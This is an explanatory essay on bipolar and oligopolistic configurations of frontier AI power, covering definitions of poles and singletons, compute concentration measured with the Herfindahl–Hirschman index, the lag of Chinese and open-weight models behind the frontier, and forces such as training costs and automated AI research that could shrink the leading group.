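# Bipolar and oligopolistic configurations of advanced AI power

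## What lies between one dominant actor and many equals

In a bipolar or oligopolistic configuration of advanced AI power, two actors, or a handful, hold the most capable AI systems, and none of them can dictate to the rest. These configurations fall between a world with a single dominant actor and one where so many actors have comparable AI that no one's share matters much. They include a standoff between the United States and China, a market with a few leading companies, and a small leading group while older and weaker systems circulate freely. "Bipolar" comes from the study of international relations and "oligopoly" from economics, and neither word fits AI perfectly.

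### Some vocabulary

The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given time, whether or not their makers have released them. Reaching it takes *compute*, the computing power that trains and runs AI systems, which in practice means huge numbers of specialised chips in data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, compares these chips to uranium in the nuclear age because both are physical inputs that states can track and withhold.

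Training produces *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Weights are data, so anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, creating an *open-weight model* that anyone can download, run and modify. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, describes one possible reason for doing this. The Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, because demand had exceeded its compute. It planned to publish the weights a week later, which would let other organisations help meet demand by hosting K3 on their own machines. The leading American developers keep their weights private, but a follower can still learn from a private model by *distillation*, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. The time a follower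 needs to reach a level the leader has already reached is its *lag*.

*Superintelligence* is AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Segal reports that many leaders of the top AI companies think it could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical. One route is *automated AI research*, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers and each advance helps produce the next. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing the next one. This matters for the balance of power because a small lead could grow into a large one, and Segal expects that in such a world the countries behind the leaders would never catch up.

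### Singletons, decisive advantage and poles

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the one-actor extreme in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The term is broader than world government, since Bostrom counts a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a machine that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code that spreads everywhere and enforces itself. A singleton can still contain enormous variety below the highest level.

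By Bostrom's definition, the difference between a bipolar world and a singleton depends on whether either power can still leave a joint arrangement. Suppose the United States and China agreed to manage AI together under rules that bound both of them and everyone else, and neither could leave. This would be a singleton because one joint agency would make the decisions at the top, although most people would call it a duopoly.

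An actor with a *decisive strategic advantage* could create a singleton alone. The essay *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* traces the term to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines it as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Later writers have tried to make that definition testable. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) requires an effective countermeasure to every possible move by an opponent. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* requires that an actor be able to unilaterally stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own, and that it plausibly have the political will to do so.

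Whether the definition of a decisive advantage should include political will is debatable. For some years after 1945, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. If the definition includes will, America's reluctance counts against its ever having had a decisive advantage, whereas if only ability counts, the question is purely military. Bostrom treated ability and willingness separately, which seems better because a new leader can quickly change a country's willingness.

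A *pole* in AI is an actor that can develop frontier AI without others' consent and that no single rival can coerce. International relations scholars have argued for decades over what makes a state a pole, and *Polarity in the context of U.S.-China competition* sorts them into three camps. The first adds up population, territory, wealth, technology and armed force. The second also considers ideological appeal and whether other states treat the country as a pole. The third counts military power and treats wealth and technology as what sustains it.

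The article sides with the military camp, and its best evidence is the Soviet Union. In 1937 it had around 14 percent of world manufacturing, compared with America's 35 percent, and its income per head was close to Latin American levels. After 1945 it was still one of two poles, because its military could block American ambitions. By the same standard, the article finds that the world today is still unipolar, since only the United States can project power globally. Segal looks at the same two countries but considers notable models, computing clusters and talent, and calls the AI world bipolar.

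The definition of an AI pole takes one point from the military camp, that an actor's status depends on whether a rival can stop it. Its share of some world total matters only so far as it affects that, so a country with a small fraction of the world's compute can be a pole. Coercion is a matter of degree, though. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", where one state can subdue its adversaries in most ways but their nuclear weapons still deter it, from a "strategic monopoly", where even their nuclear weapons no longer do. A state facing a strategic monopoly is clearly no longer a pole, while one facing subnuclear dominance is a borderline case.

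A *bipolar configuration* has two poles, with everyone else far behind or dependent on one of them. An *oligopolistic configuration* has a small number of leading actors, roughly three to ten, each of which affects the others' choices. A company belongs to the oligopoly if its new model makes competitors hurry their own, but not if nobody else changes plans. A *tiered configuration* has a small leading tier, with older or weaker capability widely available behind it. A world can be both tiered and bipolar, because "tiered" describes what happens behind the leaders, while the other two terms describe the leaders themselves.

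### Who leads in December 2026

In the United States, the leading developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, an article on why American models have pulled ahead again, reports that these three companies hold essentially all of the top ten places in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Their highest-ranked models are Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Behind them, xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia build their own models.

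China's list is longer. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. Some have unusual origins. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Meituan, a food-delivery company, released a model in June 2026, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

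The strongest Chinese model in the December ranking is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twelfth place. It is unclear how much to read into that. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index when Moonshot launched it in October. The testers then revised the index, adding real software engineering, scientific tasks and more unpublished questions. 祁 thinks the new version is closer to what matters, which is whether a model can do long and difficult work by itself. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days instead of ranks and puts K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best private models.

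These comparisons cover only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones they have not released. *AI*, Parekh's (2026) newsletter comparison of Anthropic and OpenAI, mentions that insiders at both companies fear what their unreleased systems can do. The frontier is therefore further along than any public table shows, and outsiders can't be sure that the companies would rank in the same order if unreleased models were included.

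### Counting states, firms or alliances

There are two leaders if we count states, and three, or perhaps two, if we count companies at the frontier. In late November, Parekh called the frontier a two-horse race between Anthropic and OpenAI, based on model scores, revenue, valuations and compute commitments. Eight days later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, named Google instead of OpenAI as Anthropic's rival, because Anthropic's stock market listing had changed the financial picture. Including the Chinese developers that matter in particular specialties, such as ByteDance in video, could bring the number well past ten.

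Some scholars think it is a mistake to count only states. Weymouth (2025), in *Digital Disintegration*, calls the dominant AI companies "digital warlords" because they decide who gets access to advanced AI and on what terms, and governments can't fully control them. The political analyst Ian Bremmer has argued similarly since 2021. GZERO Media's *Why governments vs Big Tech is the wrong question* revisits the futures he sketched then, which ranged from technology companies displacing governments as the main sovereigns of the digital world to a technological cold war in which states took back control.

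Counting by alliance gives yet another number of actors. Weymouth describes "techno-blocs", coalitions of governments and companies that coordinate control over chips, compute or energy and keep others out. A state can belong to several at once, perhaps one for compute and another for energy, so the blocs don't divide the world into separate camps.

Which of these counts is right depends on the question. Arms control is mostly about states, because governments sign treaties. Whether a criminal can get help from a chatbot depends on the safeguards of each company that offers one. For a chip embargo, the bloc is the right unit, because the embargo works only if the whole chain of suppliers joins in. It is a mistake to count two states, conclude that the world is bipolar, and then apply that conclusion to a problem that involves a dozen companies.

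### Three hard cases

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all answer to American law, so it is unclear whether they are three poles or three parts of one. The Pentagon partly tested this in late 2025 and early 2026, when it fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal writes that it designated the company a supply chain risk even as American forces were using Anthropic's Claude in their operations in Iran. The government could punish the company but also relied on it. Segal thinks it is still an open question whether firms or the state govern AI in the United States, whereas in China the Communist Party is clearly in command.

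Under the definition above, a company that its government can compel is a leading actor but not a pole. An oligopoly is made up of leading actors, so a world can have two poles and an oligopoly at the same time. The distinction matters because Congress could end a race between American companies with one law, but nobody can pass a law that binds both the American and Chinese governments. A company would become a pole if it built something that let it defy its own government, and Segal lists ways this could happen, from cyberattacks to new kinds of weapons.

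Two rivals whose secrets leak quickly to each other are still separate powers rather than a single shared project, because each can act without the other's permission. The leaks mainly make it harder for either to build up a decisive advantage. If the leaks stop, the follower's position depends on what it can develop itself. Soviet spies passed on American atomic secrets, but the Soviet Union also had its own weapons programme, so it remained a pole when the secrets aged. A developer that keeps up only by distilling its rival's models is in a weaker position, since the rival can try to cut it off. According to 祁, American companies are now trying to do this, which forces Chinese developers to rely more on their own compute, data and training methods. The next year or two should show whether China has kept up only through distillation or, like the Soviet Union, also has a programme that can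 sustain it.

The last case is a state that builds no frontier model but controls something every frontier model needs. The usual example is the Netherlands, where ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Weymouth groups ASML with Nvidia, which supplies 92 percent of the graphics chips in data centres, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes 65 percent of the world's contract-manufactured chips. The Netherlands is not a pole, since it has no frontier AI. But if a pole must be able to develop frontier AI without others' consent, and new chips require Dutch machines, then strictly speaking the United States is not a pole either.

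Chips already in data centres keep working whatever the Dutch government decides, so a Dutch refusal to supply would slow the leaders over years rather than stop them next month. This power to delay can weaken as customers find substitutes. Gul notes that Meituan trained its model entirely on Chinese chips. States in this position are *middle powers*, which cannot match the leaders at the frontier but control inputs, markets or alliances that the leaders need.

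### What an arrangement has to cope with

All these configurations face the same four problems. The most familiar is racing, the pressure to skip precautions to get ahead of rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state's hurried bid for dominance endangers everyone, because the state might lose control of its AI or use it against its rivals. They expect rivals to deter such bids by threatening sabotage, an idea they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

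Arms control is about whether the leaders can agree on limits and check each other's compliance. Misuse is the use of dangerous capabilities by terrorists, criminals or small hostile states. It is often a *weakest-link problem*, in which the least careful participant determines the outcome for all. Nine developers with excellent safeguards don't help much if the tenth has none.

*Value lock-in* occurs when one set of values or institutions becomes extremely hard to change. Bostrom thought that a singleton with good enough surveillance might last forever. A world with two poles might not be safe from lock-in either, since each could lock in its own system at home and agree to leave the other alone. Easing one of the four problems can also worsen another. For example, cutting the number of developers might make misuse easier to prevent but leave fewer people to decide which values prevail.

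A balance among a few powers may not last. Expensive compute and automated AI research favour whoever is already ahead, while leaks, distillation and open weights help others catch up. Bostrom considered it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, mainly because human organisation has been growing in scale since the first hunter-gatherer bands. He thought, though, that wider use of cryptography could make some kinds of singleton harder to build. In *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a world of several powers comes about when something external, such as a treaty, halts progress before anyone gets a decisive advantage, and a singleton could still emerge later. Chinese developers closed in on the American leaders for about two years, and many in the industry concluded that basic models were becoming a commodity, but the gap seemed to widen again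 in the second half of 2026. 祁 suspects that AI systems have begun to improve themselves.

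## Measuring and forecasting how concentrated frontier AI is

The number of companies building language models grew fivefold between early 2024 and spring 2026, which supports the view that AI power is spreading out. But five American companies own about 70 percent of the chips, a sign that power may be concentrating. The first figure counts developers and the second measures ownership of hardware, and neither shows which actors could stop the others.

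### Shares and the effective number of actors

Economists usually summarise concentration with the *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's market share. A monopoly has an HHI of 1, while ten equal-sized firms have an HHI of 0.1. Squaring makes large firms count for much more than small ones. The inverse, 1/HHI, is the *effective number* of actors, the number of equal-sized firms that would give the same HHI.

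Suppose four AI firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the world's compute. The HHI is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, and the effective number of firms is 3.3. If the first three firms answer to one government and the fourth to another, the two states have 90 and 10 percent. The HHI for states is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the effective number of states is 1.2. Counting states instead of firms therefore makes an oligopoly look almost like a monopoly.

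A state with a small share can still be a pole, so an effective number of 1.2 doesn't mean that the smaller state is powerless. The effective number also doesn't show how shares are distributed. It is 2 for two equal powers and about 2 for one power with 70 percent and thirty others with 1 percent each, but the second case isn't bipolar.

### Who has the compute

Most public figures on compute come from the research group Epoch AI, which converts all AI chips into a common unit. In its *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100 counts as 2.3 "H100-equivalents". The conversion uses the chips' specified speeds, but real performance also depends on memory and software.

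Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so a ranking by ownership would leave out two of the three leading developers.

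Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates chip use instead. In December 2025, OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.00 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 0.62 million. The order of the top two is uncertain, since DeepMind's figure could be from 1 million to 2.5 million. These estimates give an HHI of 0.22 and an effective number of 4.5, which indicates a fairly even split among these five companies. The effective number cannot exceed five, however, because the calculation includes only five companies, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) does not yet cover any Chinese developer.

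The choice of denominator matters even more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world had around 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and that these five developers used less than half of them. Much of the rest probably went to smaller developers, recommendation algorithms, and AI for fields such as biology and robotics. If shares are calculated out of all 16 million, the five developers contribute only about 0.03 to the HHI. If every other user were tiny, the effective number would be around 30.

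Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives an effective number of 1.8 or 1.9 countries, depending on how the remaining 18 percent is divided. One country is far ahead of the rest, although an effective number near 2 could be misread as two poles of similar size.

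China's share of the world's AI compute is the most disputed number here. It was just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, counting only chips that Chinese companies bought legally. This leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate came to 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's compute. It also leaves out foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent over the internet. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the world total, with a range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Segal gives China 15 percent of the performance of the world's chip clusters in May 2025 and the United States 75 percent, which makes the American lead at least fivefold on that measure.

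### Counting developers and customers

The simplest measure of concentration is the number of companies. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counted 9 developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of models on offer rose from 22 to 453.

A count like this gives a struggling start-up the same weight as OpenAI, so the brief also counts only the developers on what it calls the "AI Economic Frontier". This frontier consists of the models that offer the best quality available at their price. The number of developers on it rose from 2 to 8 in three years, and a typical stay lasted only a few months. The OECD still calls the market "highly oligopolistic". Fewer than eight developers are at the frontier that matters for military or political power, because a mediocre model can reach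 the economic frontier by being very cheap.

Market share would add information about size, but the OECD found the data hard to obtain. Revenue is a partial substitute, and it makes the market look very concentrated. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI. But revenue understates the reach of open-weight models, because the developer may earn nothing when a company downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own chips. Revenue is also a poor measure of a model that its developer uses only internally, and such a model could matter more than any product on sale.

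### How many months behind

Most arguments about arms races depend on how far the follower lags behind the leader. Epoch AI measures the lag between Chinese and American models with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into a single scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on it, and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. For each day since 2023, the researchers took the best Chinese model available and calculated how much earlier the best American model had been at the same level, counting scores within one point as equal. The average lag was seven months. The longest, 14 months, came just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in May 2024, and the shortest was four months. Every model at the frontier during those years was American. The data stop in December 2025, so they don't cover the past year.

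Epoch AI used a looser rule to compare open-weight models with closed ones between January and May 2026. An open model counted as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. The average lag was four months under this rule and six months when the open model had to have the higher score. The stricter figure seems a more natural measure of a race, and it fits the average gap of eight points. Frontier scores rose 20 points in about 14 months, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, and at that pace an eight-point rise takes between five and six months.

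Others have measured the lag of open-weight models differently. Raschka counts the days since closed models first reached an open model's score. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from the evaluator METR, which rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person. *How far behind are open models?* separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, look only at hacking. Barry uses a special version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several other results, including one on assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

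| What the comparison covers | Source and date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, general ability | Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Open and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Open and closed models, general ability | Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 under the stricter rule |
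| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Raschka, 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| Open and closed models, length of tasks | Mozilla, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Open and closed models, public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 4 to 6 months |
| Open and closed models, private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models?* | 8 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
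| Open and closed models, hacking | Barry, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, furniture assembly | Epoch AI, September 2026 | about 7 months |

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so the open-weight lag is also a rough guide to China's lag. Raschka's figure of 93 days therefore suggests that China was about three months behind at the start of December 2026, at least on the tests Raschka used. The open-weight lag was a less reliable guide to China's in earlier years, because American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 helped shorten it.

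It isn't clear whether open-weight models' lag behind the frontier is growing or shrinking. Epoch's general average rose from three months to four, while AISI's figure for hacking fell from an earlier range of six to ten months, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026. SPAR's research project *Close, But How Close?* (2026) compared 447 models and estimated the gap at 1.4 to 6.8 percent, depending on the method. But a few percent can be a large difference. Epoch's eight-point gap is only 5 percent of the leading score, yet it equals the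 difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

### Why the measures disagree

Once the best models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, followers can catch up on it without catching up on anything harder. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, re-examined four tests from the era of GPT-3.5. On these, the open model Llama 2 scored 40 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o were about a point apart, so those tests could no longer show much of a gap between open and closed models. Harder tests can reveal a gap again, as the revised Artificial Analysis index did for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

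Developers also tune their models to the tests. This is the most likely reason open models are about four months further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Epoch AI warns that its own index may understate the gap for the same reason. Developers' own reports of their scores were about five percentage points too high on average, but SPAR found no significant difference between Chinese and US companies, so exaggeration by Chinese companies probably doesn't explain the gap. Private benchmarks measure the gap better, though there are fewer of them and outsiders can't check the questions.

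Leaving out unreleased models biases the estimated lag in the same direction, and Epoch can score only models with enough public results. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations, and Epoch later found that it was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. Omitting a model like that can make the lag look many months shorter. Whether to count unreleased models depends on the question. A hospital worried about criminals wants to know when anyone can get a capability, while a rival government wants to know what the leader has in its data centres.

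The biggest omission from a capability index is probably the number of copies a developer can run. The index describes one copy of a model, but a developer with ten times the chips can run roughly ten times as many copies at once to write code, look for security flaws or do AI research. Two countries three months apart on the index could be much further apart in how much work their AI does. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Lag on the index is therefore a better measure for misuse, where one capable copy may be enough, while compute is better for anything that needs many AI agents.

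### Forecasting concentration

The most obvious forecasting method is to plot the lag and extend the line. Dborin did this for open-weight models in *Prediction*, a post on the AI company Doubleword's blog, and concluded that they would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

Extrapolating the lag in a straight line works badly because the lag grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better, then drops suddenly. A forecaster who draws the line just after a drop will be too optimistic about catching up. Averaging over several months helps, and so does comparing growth rates. Mozilla estimates that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can, but that the length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up about eleven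 months later, in the second half of 2027. This date is very uncertain, since a small error in either doubling time moves it a lot.

All these lags also measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. A follower three months behind may need much longer than that to reach the leader's present level, especially if the leader's AI research is speeding up.

Another approach is to forecast the cost of training a frontier model and ask who will be able to pay. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training runs grows by a factor of four to five each year, although data on closed models have been thin since early 2025. Chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. At these rates, the cost of a frontier run rises by a factor of three to almost four each year. A developer that starts level with the leaders but only doubles its budget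 each year will drop out.

This method can predict who will lead, but it is worse at predicting who will follow a few months behind, because followers can evidently match an earlier frontier with much less compute than the leaders used. Epoch AI's data include a speculative estimate that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out six months later and scored about the same, with little more than a hundredth of the training compute.

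Chip supply can be forecast furthest ahead, because factories take years to build. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's domestic supply that year, it would reach only about 11 percent. These forecasts seem fairly solid for Huawei, but China's total compute also depends on how many foreign chips it can buy, smuggle or rent, which a single US policy decision could change.

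The same kind of extrapolation works for companies. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration that Epoch AI calls naive, the two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of newly sold chips was growing only 2.5 times a year. If the world total grew at that rate and the two companies still quadrupled their compute, they would reach 80 percent in about three years. But their growth would probably slow too, because the supply of chips would limit how much compute they could rent.

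Some forecasters make predictions about particular markets. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automated work, while closed developers could dominate in areas where they can train directly on feedback from their users. It suggests that the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on the models' abilities. If that is right, revenue may be a better early indicator of that outcome than benchmark scores.

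### What would show concentration rising or falling

A single impressive release is weak evidence either way, because the gap between open models and the frontier follows a sawtooth pattern. The average gap over six months or more, measured by the same rule each time and preferably on private tests, would be much stronger evidence. If open models averaged eight months behind in the first half of 2027 under the rule that gave four months in early 2026, the frontier would clearly have pulled away. An average of two months would mean that open models had gained ground, provided the leaders weren't holding back their best models for longer than before.

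The share of compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use is the key figure to watch. In Epoch's illustration, it would be about 27 percent at the end of 2026 and 36 percent a year later. If it stayed below 20 percent, that would be evidence against the idea that the top two companies are taking over the industry. A Chinese share of compute well above 10 percent would show that power is spreading among countries, as would Huawei obtaining more memory than forecast.

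The OECD's count of 8 developers on the economic frontier is more informative than its total of 47. If that count fell to 3 and the same 3 developers stayed on the frontier for a year or more, the market would have become more concentrated, no matter how many small developers had joined it.

Concentration among firms and concentration among states can also move in opposite directions. If Meta and SpaceXAI caught up with the three American leaders, the effective number of firms at the frontier would rise, but the effective number of states might fall because an even larger share of the world's frontier AI would be under US jurisdiction.

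## Why a small group of leaders might shrink to one

Most of the forces that could shrink the leading group act on companies rather than countries. Rising training costs could drive a Californian developer out of business without bringing the United States any closer to dominating China. Automated AI research could also reduce the number of leading countries, because a lead in it might grow until no other company or country could resist the leader.

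### Training costs and the natural-monopoly dispute

A *natural monopoly* exists when one firm can supply a whole market more cheaply than two could. In symbols, C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is the cost of producing a given quantity. High fixed costs can create a natural monopoly. A second railway between two towns, for example, doubles the cost of the track without bringing many new passengers.

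Training an AI model is expensive, but answering a question with it is cheap. In INET's *Neural Network Effects*, the economist Anton Korinek describes research with Jai Vipra and adds that one model can serve many industries, from copyediting to health care, so a large developer can spread the cost of training widely. Yet in October 2024, 14 companies had models better than the original GPT-4, and competition had pushed prices close to running costs. Korinek worries that the market could still tip towards a few winners, as digital platforms did in the early 2010s.

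Goldstein and Salib (2026) say in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, a Minnesota Law Review essay, that AI is not a monopoly of any kind. They are responding to the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who want the government to regulate AI companies before one takes over the market. Goldstein and Salib argue that the cost of training a model matters only relative to the size of the market. They put the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the cost of running OpenAI's models at around $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion in 2025.

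The remaining $8 billion would pay for eight such training runs. But developers also spend heavily on research, which Goldstein and Salib give as one reason frontier companies lose money. If a company must pay for that research every year to stay at the frontier, it is a fixed cost too, and the market can support fewer developers than it could if training were the only fixed cost. Training costs are rising every year, so the number of developers the market can support will fall unless revenue keeps up.

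Goldstein and Salib also think it is cheap to follow the leaders. They argue that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves about every eight months, and that performance rises so slowly with compute that a slightly weaker model is far cheaper to train. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, and in late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a better model, for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research.

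The halving can't explain all of this. It reduces a $1 billion bill only to about $600 million over six months, whereas Moonshot roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 after six months with about a hundredth of the compute. Followers are evidently saving much more than the general trend would predict, perhaps partly by copying. If so, cheap entry depends on the leaders' methods still spreading.

The essay makes a good case that customers won't face a monopoly soon. Between January and August 2025, the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million units of input text, even as the model improved. But the AI market could be competitive even in a unipolar world, because a model six months behind can hold down the leader's prices and still be little help to a state whose rival is using the newest model to break into its military networks.

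### Users, chips and secrecy

More users can mean more data, which improves the model and attracts still more users. Korinek thinks this loop could lead to one company dominating the market, as could people's reluctance to switch from a system they know. Goldstein and Salib reply that since late 2024 the most important way to improve models has been reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the answers that turn out to be correct. Engineers build the practice environments, so a developer needs good engineers more than it needs many users. This argument is persuasive for mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer, but less so for work such as managing a project, where customers' reactions may be the best evidence of success.

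Revenue gives the leader a simpler advantage because it pays for chips and staff, but rivals can pay for those with investors' money. In 2017 Google had the money, the data centres and the transformer (the design behind modern language models), but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it.

A leader could also use better software to gain control of hardware. If its methods get twice as much work out of each chip, it can afford to outbid competitors for chips and electricity. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a company that buys up most of the world's AI compute this way. Korinek worries that cloud companies could refuse to rent computing power to rival developers. So far, though, OpenAI and Anthropic have reached the frontier mostly on rented chips. Companies that make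 their own chips can also increase competition, as Google has done by challenging Nvidia.

A developer can also build a lead by keeping its best model for internal use. Its own researchers work faster, and competitors can't distil a model they have no access to. Even announcing a model can help competitors. Forethought thinks OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build when it announced its o1 reasoning model with a graph relating performance to computing time.

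Anthropic was more careful in autumn 2026, when METR investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping methods secret costs a company little, but withholding a model means giving up sales, so a developer can withhold one only while investors or its other products cover its expenses.

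### Mergers, failures and national projects

A company that loses money and then misses a generation of models may not be able to pay for the next one. A competitor can then buy its chips and hire its staff. Google has already merged DeepMind with its other AI research. Microsoft and Amazon have close ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Goldstein and Salib stress that the backers do not own either start-up outright.

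A government could combine its developers into a national project. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together would have more than two and a half times as much compute as OpenAI alone. Merging them would turn three leading companies into one, but China would still be a pole. The merger would also leave fewer independent teams trying different ideas, and one bad decision could delay the whole country's AI development.

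The larger effect might be on how quickly technology spreads abroad. Forethought expects American companies to compete fiercely for foreign customers, who would learn from what they bought. A single project under government control could refuse those sales.

### How a lag becomes a gap

If a follower is always six months behind and frontier capability grows fourfold a year, the leader's models are twice as capable as the follower's, because 4^0.5 = 2. If growth speeds up to sixteenfold a year, the same lag makes them four times as capable. In general, the ratio is g^L, where g is the yearly growth factor and L is the lag in years. "Capability" here means a quantity that can be multiplied, such as *effective compute*, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

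The calculation assumes that the follower speeds up too. If both grow sixteenfold a year, a follower with half the leader's capability is only three months behind. When progress accelerates, the lag in months can shrink while the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays the same or rises, so a shrinking lag doesn't prove that followers are catching up.

### When a lead feeds itself

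Automated research could make growth depend on the capability that a developer has already reached. A simple equation for this is

growth rate of C = k × C^b

where C is capability, k reflects resources such as chips, and b is the strength of the feedback. If b is zero, capability grows exponentially, and two developers with the same k keep the same ratio forever. If b is negative, because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, the follower gradually catches up in relative terms. The leader's relative advantage keeps widening if b is positive.

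Take b = 1 and k = 0.25 a year, and let the leader start with twice the follower's capability.

| Months from the start | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 18 | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 21 | 16 | 1.78 | 9 |

The follower takes the same path as the leader two years later, so it is still two years behind at month 21, but the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows. The equation makes the leader's capability infinite at month 24, which can't happen, so b must fall at some point. How far ahead the leader gets depends on when b falls.

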